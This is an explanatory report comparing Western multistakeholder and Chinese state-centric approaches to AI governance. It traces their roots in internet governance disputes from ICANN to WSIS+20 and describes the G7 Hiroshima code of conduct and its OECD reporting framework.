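# Multistakeholder and State-Centric Models of AI Governance in Chinese and Western Forums

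## The two models and the forums that embody them

AI governance is the laws, agreements, standards and promises through which governments, companies and other organisations try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. No single body makes these rules for the whole world, and governments disagree about who should. In forums led by the rich democracies, companies, technical experts and, less consistently, civil society groups take part alongside officials, and most of what they agree on is voluntary. China's government wants states to decide, with the United Nations at the centre and companies and experts in a supporting role. The Western approach is usually called multistakeholder, and the Chinese approach multilateral or state-centric.

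Two signings show the difference. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and one Chinese firm, Zhipu (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). Each company promised to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below set thresholds. On 16 July 2026, in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries, but no companies, signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories named in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) are foreign ministers, other ministers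 and a senior official of the Russian presidential office. Five more countries signed on 31 July, represented by ministers, ambassadors and, in Vietnam's case, a chargé d'affaires (Fudan University, 2026).

Companies made the detailed promises about frontier models in Seoul, while states made the founding commitments in Shanghai, but governments also reached agreements in Seoul, and companies and academics also gathered in Shanghai. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration, which is reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, then agreed a statement about developing shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.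 In Shanghai, the conference that opened the day after the signing drew guests from industry and 1,568 experts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

### What the words mean

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments, with or without an equal say. Multilateral governance is rule-making among governments, usually in a body where only states are members and vote. The state-centric model is more a view about authority than a procedure. In this view, governments have the final say over technology policy and assign other actors their roles.

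The political scientist John Ruggie defined multilateralism in 1992 as an institutional form that coordinates three or more states on the basis of "generalized" principles of conduct, meaning rules that apply to a whole class of actions regardless of who gains in a particular case. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis 2015) offers a parallel definition of multistakeholder governance. It requires at least two of four classes of actors (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society) to work together on issues they regard as public, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Authority can be spread equally, as when every voter has one vote, or unequally, as when the branches of a government hold different powers. Pure hierarchy does not count, because an actor who can only obey has no part in governing.

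Four classes of actors can be combined in eleven ways, counting groups of two or more. Each combination can spread authority in two ways, which makes 22 forms of multistakeholder governance. Two people who defend "the multistakeholder model" may well be defending different forms of it. Raymond and DeNardis treat this variation as a finding. They describe multilateralism as a settled institution with one class of member and formal equality among members, while multistakeholder arrangements differ from case to case.

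Most of the practical argument is about the words "with or without an equal say". *Use and Abuse of MSism*, an essay on the history of the term, distinguishes people who think all stakeholders should participate on an equal footing from people who think one primary stakeholder should consult the others and then decide. If consultation is enough, a ministry that holds hearings and then writes the rule alone is running a multistakeholder process, one that differs very little from the state-centric model. Under Raymond and DeNardis's stricter definition, this process would not count as multistakeholder unless it gave the people at the hearings some authority of their own.

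The Chinese position predates the current interest in AI. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a member of the UN working group on internet governance in the mid-2000s, saw an American view there that the private sector should lead and a Chinese-backed view that governments should, according to CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and its discontents*. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same preference in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and reads it as making countries the only actors in international cooperation on AI. In a joint submission, China and the G77, a bloc of developing countries at the UN, similarly wrote that the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation that followed in 2024, "must be a States-led process".

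### Why "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" are not opposites

A forum can be both multilateral and multistakeholder, since "multilateral" describes who decides and "multistakeholder" describes who takes part. Natorski reviewed the main intergovernmental work on AI up to mid-2025 and found that companies, academics and civil society groups took part in nearly all of it, but mostly at the consultation stage. States kept control of the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation.

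Western-led processes can include non-state groups early on and still leave later decisions to governments. For the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, an expert group with members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and the technical community drafted an input document. Intergovernmental bodies then reworked and adopted it, while the chair steered towards a text that the United States could accept. In the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI convention, companies and civil society organisations joined the preparatory work, but the states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage. The United States, which had argued for private-sector leadership of the internet, requested the exclusion because it did not want countries' positions made public.

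Natorski's sample skews the result because it consists largely of frameworks that governments set up, where one would expect governments to be in charge. It provides much less evidence about arrangements that companies run among themselves. But the sample is close to the right one for the forums that matter in the dispute between China and the West.

Some newer bodies mix the categories more thoroughly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a commission of roughly 44 members that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch in July 2026. The commission includes both heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

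### Four questions to ask of a forum

The labels "multistakeholder" and "state-centric" are too broad to show how a forum works, so it helps to ask who sits and votes in it, who writes the text, who is bound by that text, and who checks compliance.

The answers often differ, since a company can attend a meeting without having a vote, or carry an obligation that officials helped to draft. Companies and officials shared the drafting of the Seoul commitments, which South Korea's science minister described in the UK government announcement as the work of companies "in collaboration with" the two host governments. The obligation falls on the companies alone. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they set their own risk thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments "as appropriate". They also promise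 to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether they keep to their frameworks, which leaves them free to involve no outsiders.

The Seoul commitments probably qualify as multistakeholder under Raymond and DeNardis's test, because they involve two classes of actor, states and firms, with authority divided unequally between them. The test does not require civil society, so an arrangement can be multistakeholder without being open to the public, even if a government or company uses the two terms as synonyms.

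A few institutions come up constantly in this field:

- The G7 is a club of seven rich democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) in which the EU also takes part.
- The OECD has 38 member countries, and it collects the reports that companies file under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.
- The UN General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 member states one vote, and its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, not law.
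- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for information and communication technologies. It develops technical standards and runs the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva.
- China's foreign ministry conducts the country's AI diplomacy, and its minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement for China.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and AI services at home, and sometimes appears abroad or as a host of international meetings.

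Put to four of the main forums, the questions get these answers:

| Forum | Who sits and votes | Who writes the text | Who carries the obligation | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments decide; other states and companies can join as supporters | G7 governments | AI developers, voluntarily | Developers report on themselves; the OECD collects the reports |
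| AI summits (from 2023) | Governments endorse declarations; invited companies, academics and civil society attend | Host governments lead; companies shared in the Seoul pledges | Governments for declarations, companies for the Seoul pledges, neither under legal penalty | No official inspector; outside groups keep count |
| WAICO (signed 2026) | Member states | Governments, on China's proposal | Member states | Nobody yet; China and its partners are still setting the body up |
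| UN Global Dialogue (from 2026) | All 193 UN members, with other stakeholders in the room; no binding votes | The General Assembly set the terms; two ambassadors chaired the first session | Nobody; it is a place for discussion | Nothing to check; a separate scientific panel supplies evidence |

Governments rank highest in the first column of every row. The G7 adopted its Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023 and later set up a Friends Group, which by Natorski's count contains 54 states and the EU. Companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI belong to a separate "Partners' Community", together with civil society groups and international organisations. The AI summits, which Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and South Korea and France continued, are similar. Only government representatives endorsed the final declarations, with 28 participants doing so at Bletchley Park and more than 60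 in Paris in 2025.

The forums differ more over who carries the obligation. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments apply to the organisations that build the models. WAICO's agreement is between states, so any duty on a company would have to come through its own government. Both designs can leave developers without a binding duty, because a developer can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking any law and a state can join an organisation without requiring anything of its developers.

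Under both models, there is little checking of whether participants keep their commitments. The most useful tally for the Seoul commitments comes from outside the summit process. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. By then, twenty had agreed to do so. WAICO has no record to examine yet. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported that it had grown to 38 founding states by November 2026, when China became the first to ratify, and that the foreign ministry was still talking about getting it into operation.

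The UN Global Dialogue is the hardest of the four to place. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics, civil society and the technical community. According to Tanner and colleagues, the organisers had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. Respondents selected themselves, so this is not a survey of world opinion, but it does suggest that the choice of who takes part affects what gets discussed.

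### Who counts as "Western" and "Chinese"

"Western" refers loosely to the G7 countries, the EU and the partners that host or lead forums with them. It includes Japan and South Korea, which are Western only in the diplomatic sense. "Chinese" forums are those that China's government proposes or hosts. The Chinese model also includes the pledges that state-backed industry bodies organise in China. The UN belongs to neither side, and both have used it.

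Some governments also take part in both sides' forums. WAICO's first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. (Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues spoke of "few African participants", which seems inconsistent with ten out of 29.) No G7 country signed, but Natorski lists two of the signatories, Laos and Vietnam, as members of the G7's Friends Group. Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

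Western governments disagree about whether AI rules should be legally binding. The EU has a binding AI Act, though Tanner and colleagues note that it has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, even as the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Washington has also rejected central global governance of AI since 2025, and it objected strongly when the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). It still makes agreements with other states, such as Pax Silica, a coalition of governments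 that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026.

Company executives, meanwhile, have gained more direct access to government leaders. France invited the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, to a working lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. The invitation gave the executives no vote, but most civil society groups do not get this kind of access.

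The Chinese government endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and Chinese firms have signed the Seoul commitments, which came from a forum hosted by Britain and South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, making three Chinese companies out of twenty (MLex, 2025). In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had agreed to a domestic set of safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found these commitments close to the Seoul text, in places word for word. China therefore uses voluntary company promises too, and the two models differ in how close the state is to the body that collects them.

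## How the dispute over who runs the internet shaped both models

Governments had been arguing for about twenty years over who should run the internet before they began to argue about AI, and much of the older dispute carried over. Most of the phrases diplomats now use about AI come from it, and some of the groups of countries are the same.

### What there was to govern

The internet consists of many separate networks whose owners have agreed to exchange traffic. Nobody runs all of it, but a few things only work if everyone coordinates. Each machine that others need to reach must have its own numerical address. The domain name system has to translate the names people use, such as example.org, into these addresses and give the same answer everywhere. Equipment from different makers also has to follow the same technical standards.

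Engineers write most of the standards in open groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can join, and regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to network operators. Names have caused more diplomatic trouble because the naming system relies on one master list, the root zone file, which all the root servers use. To find example.org, a computer queries a root server for the location of the ".org" directory, then queries that directory for the address. Whoever approves changes to the root zone file decides which top-level domains exist and who operates each country's domain, such as ".cn" for China.

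The US government controlled the internet's domain name system in the 1990s because the network had grown out of research it paid for. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the system. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Formation of ICANN*, officials consulted on a first plan, the Green Paper, and then proposed in a White Paper that a private non-profit corporation should take over. In October 1998 the department approved the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) for this role.

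In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), the U.S. Department of Commerce and ICANN agreed to jointly design and test procedures for allocating addresses, overseeing the root servers and deciding when to add top-level domains. One of their stated principles was "private, bottom-up coordination", but the department kept oversight until it was satisfied that the private sector could take over. The agreement was due to end on 30 September 2000, but the parties extended it five times, according to the news report *U.S. Still Has Keys to ICANN*, and a Commerce official told a hearing that the U.S. government would keep controlling changes to the master file for the foreseeable future.

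Other governments could object to this arrangement because a private corporation was deciding questions of public policy and because one government had a power over the network that the rest lacked. Ending the United States' role would remove the inequality between governments but leave the corporation in place. China and many developing countries wanted to change both.

### The bargain at Tunis

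The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says it began in hostility. In its account, the people who built and used the internet had worked out ways of governing themselves between 1996 and 2000, and governments used WSIS to reassert control over communications.

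Governments meeting in Geneva could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a group to study the question. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity. They defined internet governance as the joint work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the internet. They added that these roles would differ from issue to issue and sometimes overlap.

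The members then listed the roles. Companies and civil society groups both appear as participants in policymaking, while oversight, treaty-making and the adoption of laws appear only under governments. On oversight the group could not settle on one answer, although its members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. They offered four options:

- A council of governments, anchored in the UN, would take over the Commerce Department's functions, with companies and civil society as advisers.
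- A differently designed international council would handle policy issues that touched national interests, again with governments in the lead.
- A government-led council would make policy and oversee a reformed, privately led ICANN, and a separate open forum would host discussion.
- There would be no new oversight body, though governments might get a stronger advisory committee inside ICANN.

CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* noted at the time that the United States had just announced it would not give up the root zone file. This left little chance of a council. In the final agreement, WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, governments adopted the working group's definition and its idea of a forum, but created no council and left ICANN alone. In exchange, the states that had wanted a council got several strongly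 worded sentences about the authority of governments.

The working group had used the phrase "on an equal footing" to describe how all stakeholders would meet in the new forum, but the Tunis Agenda's chapter on the internet uses it to describe governments in relation to one another.

Both sides have quoted the chapter ever since:

| Paragraphs | What governments agreed | State-centric reading | Multistakeholder reading |
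| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | Governments, companies and civil society govern the internet "in their respective roles" | The roles differ, and making policy is the role of states | All three groups take part in making the rules |
| 35–37 | "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States"; a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels" | States decide and others contribute | States' authority covers public policy, while management "should involve all stakeholders" |
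| 68–71 | All governments have an equal role; "enhanced cooperation" will let them carry it out | A mandate for a process among governments, still unfulfilled | Day-to-day technical matters are excluded, and every group takes part in the process |
| 72–77 | The UN will convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF) with no oversight function | A place to talk, and no substitute for enhanced cooperation | An open forum that leaves the existing institutions in charge |

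Both readings can be made in good faith. Paragraph 35 favors the state-centric reading, because the words "sovereign right" are hard to explain away. Supporters of the multistakeholder reading can point out that governments left existing arrangements in place and said in paragraph 55 that these had "worked effectively" with the private sector leading day-to-day operations.

Policy and operations are hard to separate. Adding a line to the root zone file is a technical act, but when a company applied to run ".xxx", a domain for pornography, several governments objected on public policy grounds, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011. The Internet Governance Project argues that stakeholders could never have kept to their respective roles, because the roles are not separate in practice. On this view, the diplomats at Tunis hid the conflict between the two models without resolving it.

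"Enhanced cooperation" was supposed to begin by the end of March 2006, but governments had not agreed on what it was. A UN commission later set up two working groups on the question, the second of which met from 2016 to 2018 without producing any substantive action. The IGF, meanwhile, held its first meeting in Athens in 2006, and by 2025 people had set up more than 170 national, regional and youth versions of it.

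### Dubai, São Paulo and the end of American oversight

In December 2012 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, held a conference in Dubai to update a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states came, with 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Only states can sign an ITU treaty, so the setting favoured those who wanted governments to have more say.

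On 14 December, 89 states signed the new treaty and 55 did not (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). A few of the 151 are in neither figure. These figures count signatures, though people sometimes call them a vote. Delegates did vote on one sentence in the preamble, which recognised a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. Opponents objected that human rights belong to individuals, not to states.

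China, Russia and most of the African and Arab states signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts, while the United States, Britain and Canada refused. The ITU's list of signatories, *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts*, also includes Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. India, Japan, Kenya and every member of the EU are missing from it, so the division was not simply between the West and the rest.

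The refusing states objected to articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and to a resolution describing a larger future role for the ITU, according to Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012). The ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, replied that the treaty contained no provisions on the internet. Delegates had also added a sentence excluding the content of communications from the treaty's scope. Touré's defence was accurate about the treaty's articles but less convincing about the whole package, because governments had attached a non-binding resolution stating that all governments "should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance".

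This sentence came almost word for word from paragraph 68 of the Tunis Agenda, which the United States had accepted seven years earlier. The main change was the setting, since the sentence had appeared beside the definition and the IGF in Tunis but now accompanied a treaty in an agency where states vote. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, told the conference that "Internet policy should not be determined by member states". Taken literally, this went further than anything his government had signed in Tunis. Google supported the refusal and accused many of the governments in Dubai of wanting more censorship. Lawrence Strickling, the US official responsible for internet policy, reported on his return that the conference had failed to reach consensus (Strickling (2012), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling*).

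The American position soon became harder to defend. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored internet traffic and foreign leaders, including Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Brazil responded by inviting governments, companies and civil society groups to a meeting in São Paulo rather than pushing for a UN council, even though it had signed the treaty in Dubai.

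NETmundial, held on 23 and 24 April 2014, was an attempt to let all the groups write a text together. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and /1Net, a coalition of internet organisations, organised it. NETmundial (2014) reports that 1,480 people from 97 countries took part, some of them remotely, after volunteers had sent in 188 contributions. The resulting text was non-binding, but it differed from the Tunis text on one important point. NETmundial's *Internet Governance Process Principles* (2014) states that stakeholders' roles should be interpreted "in a flexible manner with reference to the issue under discussion". This restored the working group's idea that roles change with the subject, and it removed states' automatic claim to policy. Russia and Cuba objected to the final statement.

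The US government had made its own concession a few weeks earlier. On 14 March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that dealt with ICANN, announced that it would hand its role to "the global Internet multistakeholder community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. NTIA ruled out any plan to replace it with another government or an intergovernmental organisation.

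The handover took until 2016, sixteen years past the original deadline. Opponents went to court in Texas to stop it and lost, and on 1 October the contract for ICANN's core functions expired (Strickling (2016), in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*). The NTIA reported that on 20 October it also released Verisign, which maintains the root zone file, from having to get American approval for each change, so no government had to approve changes to the file any more.

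This dealt with the complaint that one government had more power than the others. States that wanted policy authority still didn't get it, since governments only advise ICANN's board. But the multistakeholder camp now had a working example of its model, which it had lacked in Tunis because a single state was still supervising the supposedly private system.

### China's own account

China's government had explained its view before Dubai. In a 2010 white paper, *The Internet in China*, the State Council's information office said the internet on Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty and called for the UN to play a full part in running the internet internationally. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the General Assembly a draft code of conduct for information security. The draft's preamble repeated the Tunis sentence about states' policy authority.

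These texts rest on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its territory and to take an equal part in governing it internationally. The domestic part is uncontroversial if it only means that national law applies online, as it does in every country. Critics object to how the Chinese government applies it, including by blocking foreign sites such as Google and Facebook and censoring domestic ones. The international part appeals to many governments that do neither, because they too have little say in bodies based in the United States.

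China also set up its own forum, the World Internet Conference, which first met in November 2014 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, with the Cyberspace Administration of China among its organisers. The guest list looked multistakeholder, with executives, officials and engineers attending, but guests had little say in drafting the conference declaration. Late on the last night, the organisers slid a draft under their hotel room doors and asked for any changes by morning. The draft called for respect for each country's internet sovereignty. Some guests objected, and the organisers closed the conference without announcing the declaration.

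Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of the Chinese position at the second Wuzhen conference, on 16 December 2015. He asked states to respect each other's right to choose their own path of internet development and their own regulation. He said international governance should follow "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", in the official English translation, and listed the parties as governments, international organisations, internet companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens. He also said that decisions should not be dictated by one party or settled by a few parties among themselves.

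Xi's list is about as broad as anything in the Tunis Agenda, but it does not show that he had accepted the multistakeholder view. His Chinese word for "multi-party" means "many parties". Chinese versions of UN documents use a longer term for "multistakeholder", which refers to parties with an interest at stake, and Xi did not use it. His formula also did not specify who decides when the parties disagree.

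The International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace, which China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration published in March 2017, calls for all parties to contribute according to their capacity and for governments to take the lead, particularly on public policy and security. Under Raymond and DeNardis's test, this arrangement is multistakeholder only if parties other than governments make some decisions on their own.

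The strategy's practical requests were more moderate than its critics might expect. China wanted the UN to lead in coordinating positions and the IGF to have steady funding and more capacity to make decisions. It asked governments to make ICANN a truly independent international institution, not to abolish it. American oversight of ICANN had ended five months earlier, so China's remaining objection was presumably that ICANN is a Californian corporation under American law.

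In 2022 the Wuzhen conference became a permanent international organisation based in Beijing, and it now has a committee on AI. The older principle is still in use, most recently in a Chinese paper on "digital sovereignty" from July 2026.

### The twenty-year review

Governments had agreed to review the results of WSIS in 2025, in a process known as WSIS+20. The review would decide whether the IGF continued, because the mandate they had renewed in 2010 and 2015 was running out again. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the talks at the UN in New York.

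For several months the process was fairly open. The two ambassadors published a first outline in June and a full draft in August, and received more than 100 written comments from many kinds of groups. Then, on 9 December, governments began the final negotiations in a basement room and excluded everyone else. Even an advisory board that the ambassadors had created to link governments with the other participants could not send a silent observer.

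CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that the talks nearly failed. By 11 December, most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which mark disputed text. The ambassadors circulated a compromise that would pass if nobody objected by a deadline. On 12 December, a few governments objected to 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Another version failed over the weekend. The president of the General Assembly then put together a final text overnight, and governments adopted it without a vote on 17 December.

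Nobody had opposed a permanent IGF, but the old question of what governments should have for themselves was harder to settle. According to the Internet Governance Project, some states in the G77 and China group wanted a separate forum for governments only. CircleID describes a slightly different proposal for a governmental track inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Either would have finally given "enhanced cooperation" a dedicated venue.

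In paragraph 101 of its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". *WSIS+20* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, leaves open whether the dialogue will go beyond the forum's existing track for parliamentarians.

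The speeches at the adoption, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), show that the two readings of the Tunis Agenda had changed little. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that others had weakened the language on a segment for governments. Iran's delegate cited the agenda's promise of cooperation among governments "on an equal footing" and complained that the new text treated the IGF as a substitute for it. India welcomed the permanent IGF but insisted on "the primary role of states" in global decisions. Two days later, *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025) cited the same agenda's definition as underpinning the multistakeholder model.

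The United States had changed its position more than any other participant. It had defended the multistakeholder approach at the UN for two decades and still endorsed it in New York, but its delegate also had "serious reservations" about international organisations setting standards that legitimise international governance of the internet. The delegation rejected references to the Global Digital Compact and to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and dismissed a planned AI fellowship for officials from developing countries as more bureaucracy. It had considered forcing a vote. A group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF. Payne and McDonald (2026) noticed in *Twenty Years On* that the United States and Russia often objected to similar paragraphs.

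Observers disagreed about whether the outcome was good for the IGF. Rosas, a director at the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's standards and growth, called it "a significant victory". The forum no longer has to seek renewal every ten years, and governments had reaffirmed that internet governance must stay multistakeholder. The Internet Governance Project was less pleased, because it had wanted to end WSIS and make the IGF an independent body alongside ICANN. Instead, it argued, the UN had absorbed the forum, and it was unclear whether this would make the UN more open or the forum more governmental.

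"Swallowed" exaggerates the change, because the UN Secretary-General has convened the IGF from the start and the resolution refers to a "continued" secretariat in a UN department. Only the forum's permanent place in the UN's structure and budget procedures is new. UN officials estimated the extra cost at about $1.4 million, including six posts, and warned that they could deliver only if the UN had the cash. Within weeks the United States had withdrawn from 66 international bodies, including, according to Payne and McDonald, the department that administers the IGF. Lack of money may become a bigger threat to the forum than government control.

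But "victory" also overstates the outcome, and Payne and McDonald's description, a "defensive success", seems about right. The IGF still makes no decisions, so its survival secures a place to talk but leaves the question of authority unresolved. CircleID counted 51 references to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach in the new document, against 22 in the Tunis Agenda. That is a real change in diplomatic habits, though governments wrote those references in a room that stakeholders could not enter.

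### What carried over to AI

Much of the vocabulary of both models comes from the dispute over who runs the internet. When China and the G77 asked for a "States-led process" on the Global Digital Compact, they restated the Tunis position on policy authority. In the WSIS+20 document, governments describe the UN's dialogue on AI as involving "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which again leaves open who has the final say.

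The coalitions in the internet dispute partly carried over to AI. The G7 countries stayed out of the Dubai treaty in 2012 and out of WAICO in 2026. Among the Shanghai signatories named earlier, China, Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Vietnam and Kazakhstan had also signed in Dubai, while Belarus, Serbia and Laos had not. South Korea signed in Dubai and later hosted the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments. Brazil has been on both sides for so long that it is better to treat its position as separate. The Dubai list is therefore useful only as a first guess about where a country stands on AI.

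As in the internet dispute, China turns to the UN, while Western governments do much of their work in smaller or more open settings. The Western governments' reason has changed, however. In the internet dispute they were protecting existing institutions, but for AI they had to create new processes, such as the G7's code of conduct and the AI summits.

CircleID suggests that the Tunis definition is broad enough to cover AI and that there is "no need to reinvent the wheel". The definition is a reasonable description of who might take part, but it is less helpful on who holds power. Engineers, registries and ICANN were already coordinating the internet when most governments arrived, so the multistakeholder camp could argue that states should not break something that worked. The United States was the exception, having been involved from the beginning, and it took eighteen years to give up its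 oversight of ICANN. The coordinating bodies also had leverage over companies, because a network operator that ignores the common standards or uses its own list of domain names cuts itself off from everyone else.

Unlike the internet, frontier AI has no shared file that every model depends on, and a company can train and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its competitors. The engineers who wrote internet standards came from many organisations and published their work, whereas much of the expertise in AI is inside the same few companies whose conduct is in question. Many of the people who represent the technical community in AI governance will therefore work for the companies that the rules cover.

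Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and either government can pass a law that binds its own companies without other countries' consent. Other countries have no AI equivalent of ICANN to join or of the root zone to contest. At WSIS+20, the G77 asked for help building AI skills and for technology transfer, according to Global Partners Digital. For a country with no frontier developer, these may matter more than a seat in a forum.

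## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its company reports

The G7 governments had no existing AI institutions to defend, so they began by writing guidance for companies. Their leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That October, the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct (G7, 2023). According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, ministers endorsed both on 1 December as part of a wider policy package.

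Companies had already promised some of what the code contains. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American developer Inflection AI praised the G7 for building on the commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023 and extending them beyond the United States. Two sentences in the code begin "Organizations commit to", even though governments issued the text and each organisation decides for itself whether to follow it.

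### What the eleven actions ask for

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Actions 1, 2 and 6 are about risk and security. Developers should test their systems before and after release, partly with independent outsiders, watch for misuse, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
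- Actions 3, 4, 5 and 7 are about openness. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose how they manage risk, and help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
- Actions 8 and 9 are about priorities. Developers should put money into safety research and build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
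- Actions 10 and 11 cover technical standards, data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

The first action lists fairly specific risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code is much less specific about how companies should address them. The G7 calls the whole document "voluntary guidance". The phrase "where appropriate" occurs seven times, and developers need to mark AI-generated content only "where technically feasible", which leaves each company to judge what is appropriate or feasible.

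Under the code's strictest sentence, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The sentence does not define "substantial", and unlike the Seoul commitments seven months later, the code has no provision for companies to set their own threshold.

The G7 governments presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The G7 governments also promised to propose tools for monitoring whether companies followed the code.

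### How the reporting works

In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers met in Trento, Italy, and committed to developing those tools. The G7 then asked the OECD to work out how to monitor voluntary use of the code, as *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. The OECD developed a questionnaire with input from companies, academics and civil society. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The finished version came out at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Companies and civil society groups therefore helped shape the questions, but only after governments had settled the topics.

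Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven sections. ("HAIP" is short for Hiroshima AI Process.) The sections cover:

- how an organisation identifies risks
- how it manages risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
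- what it does for the public good

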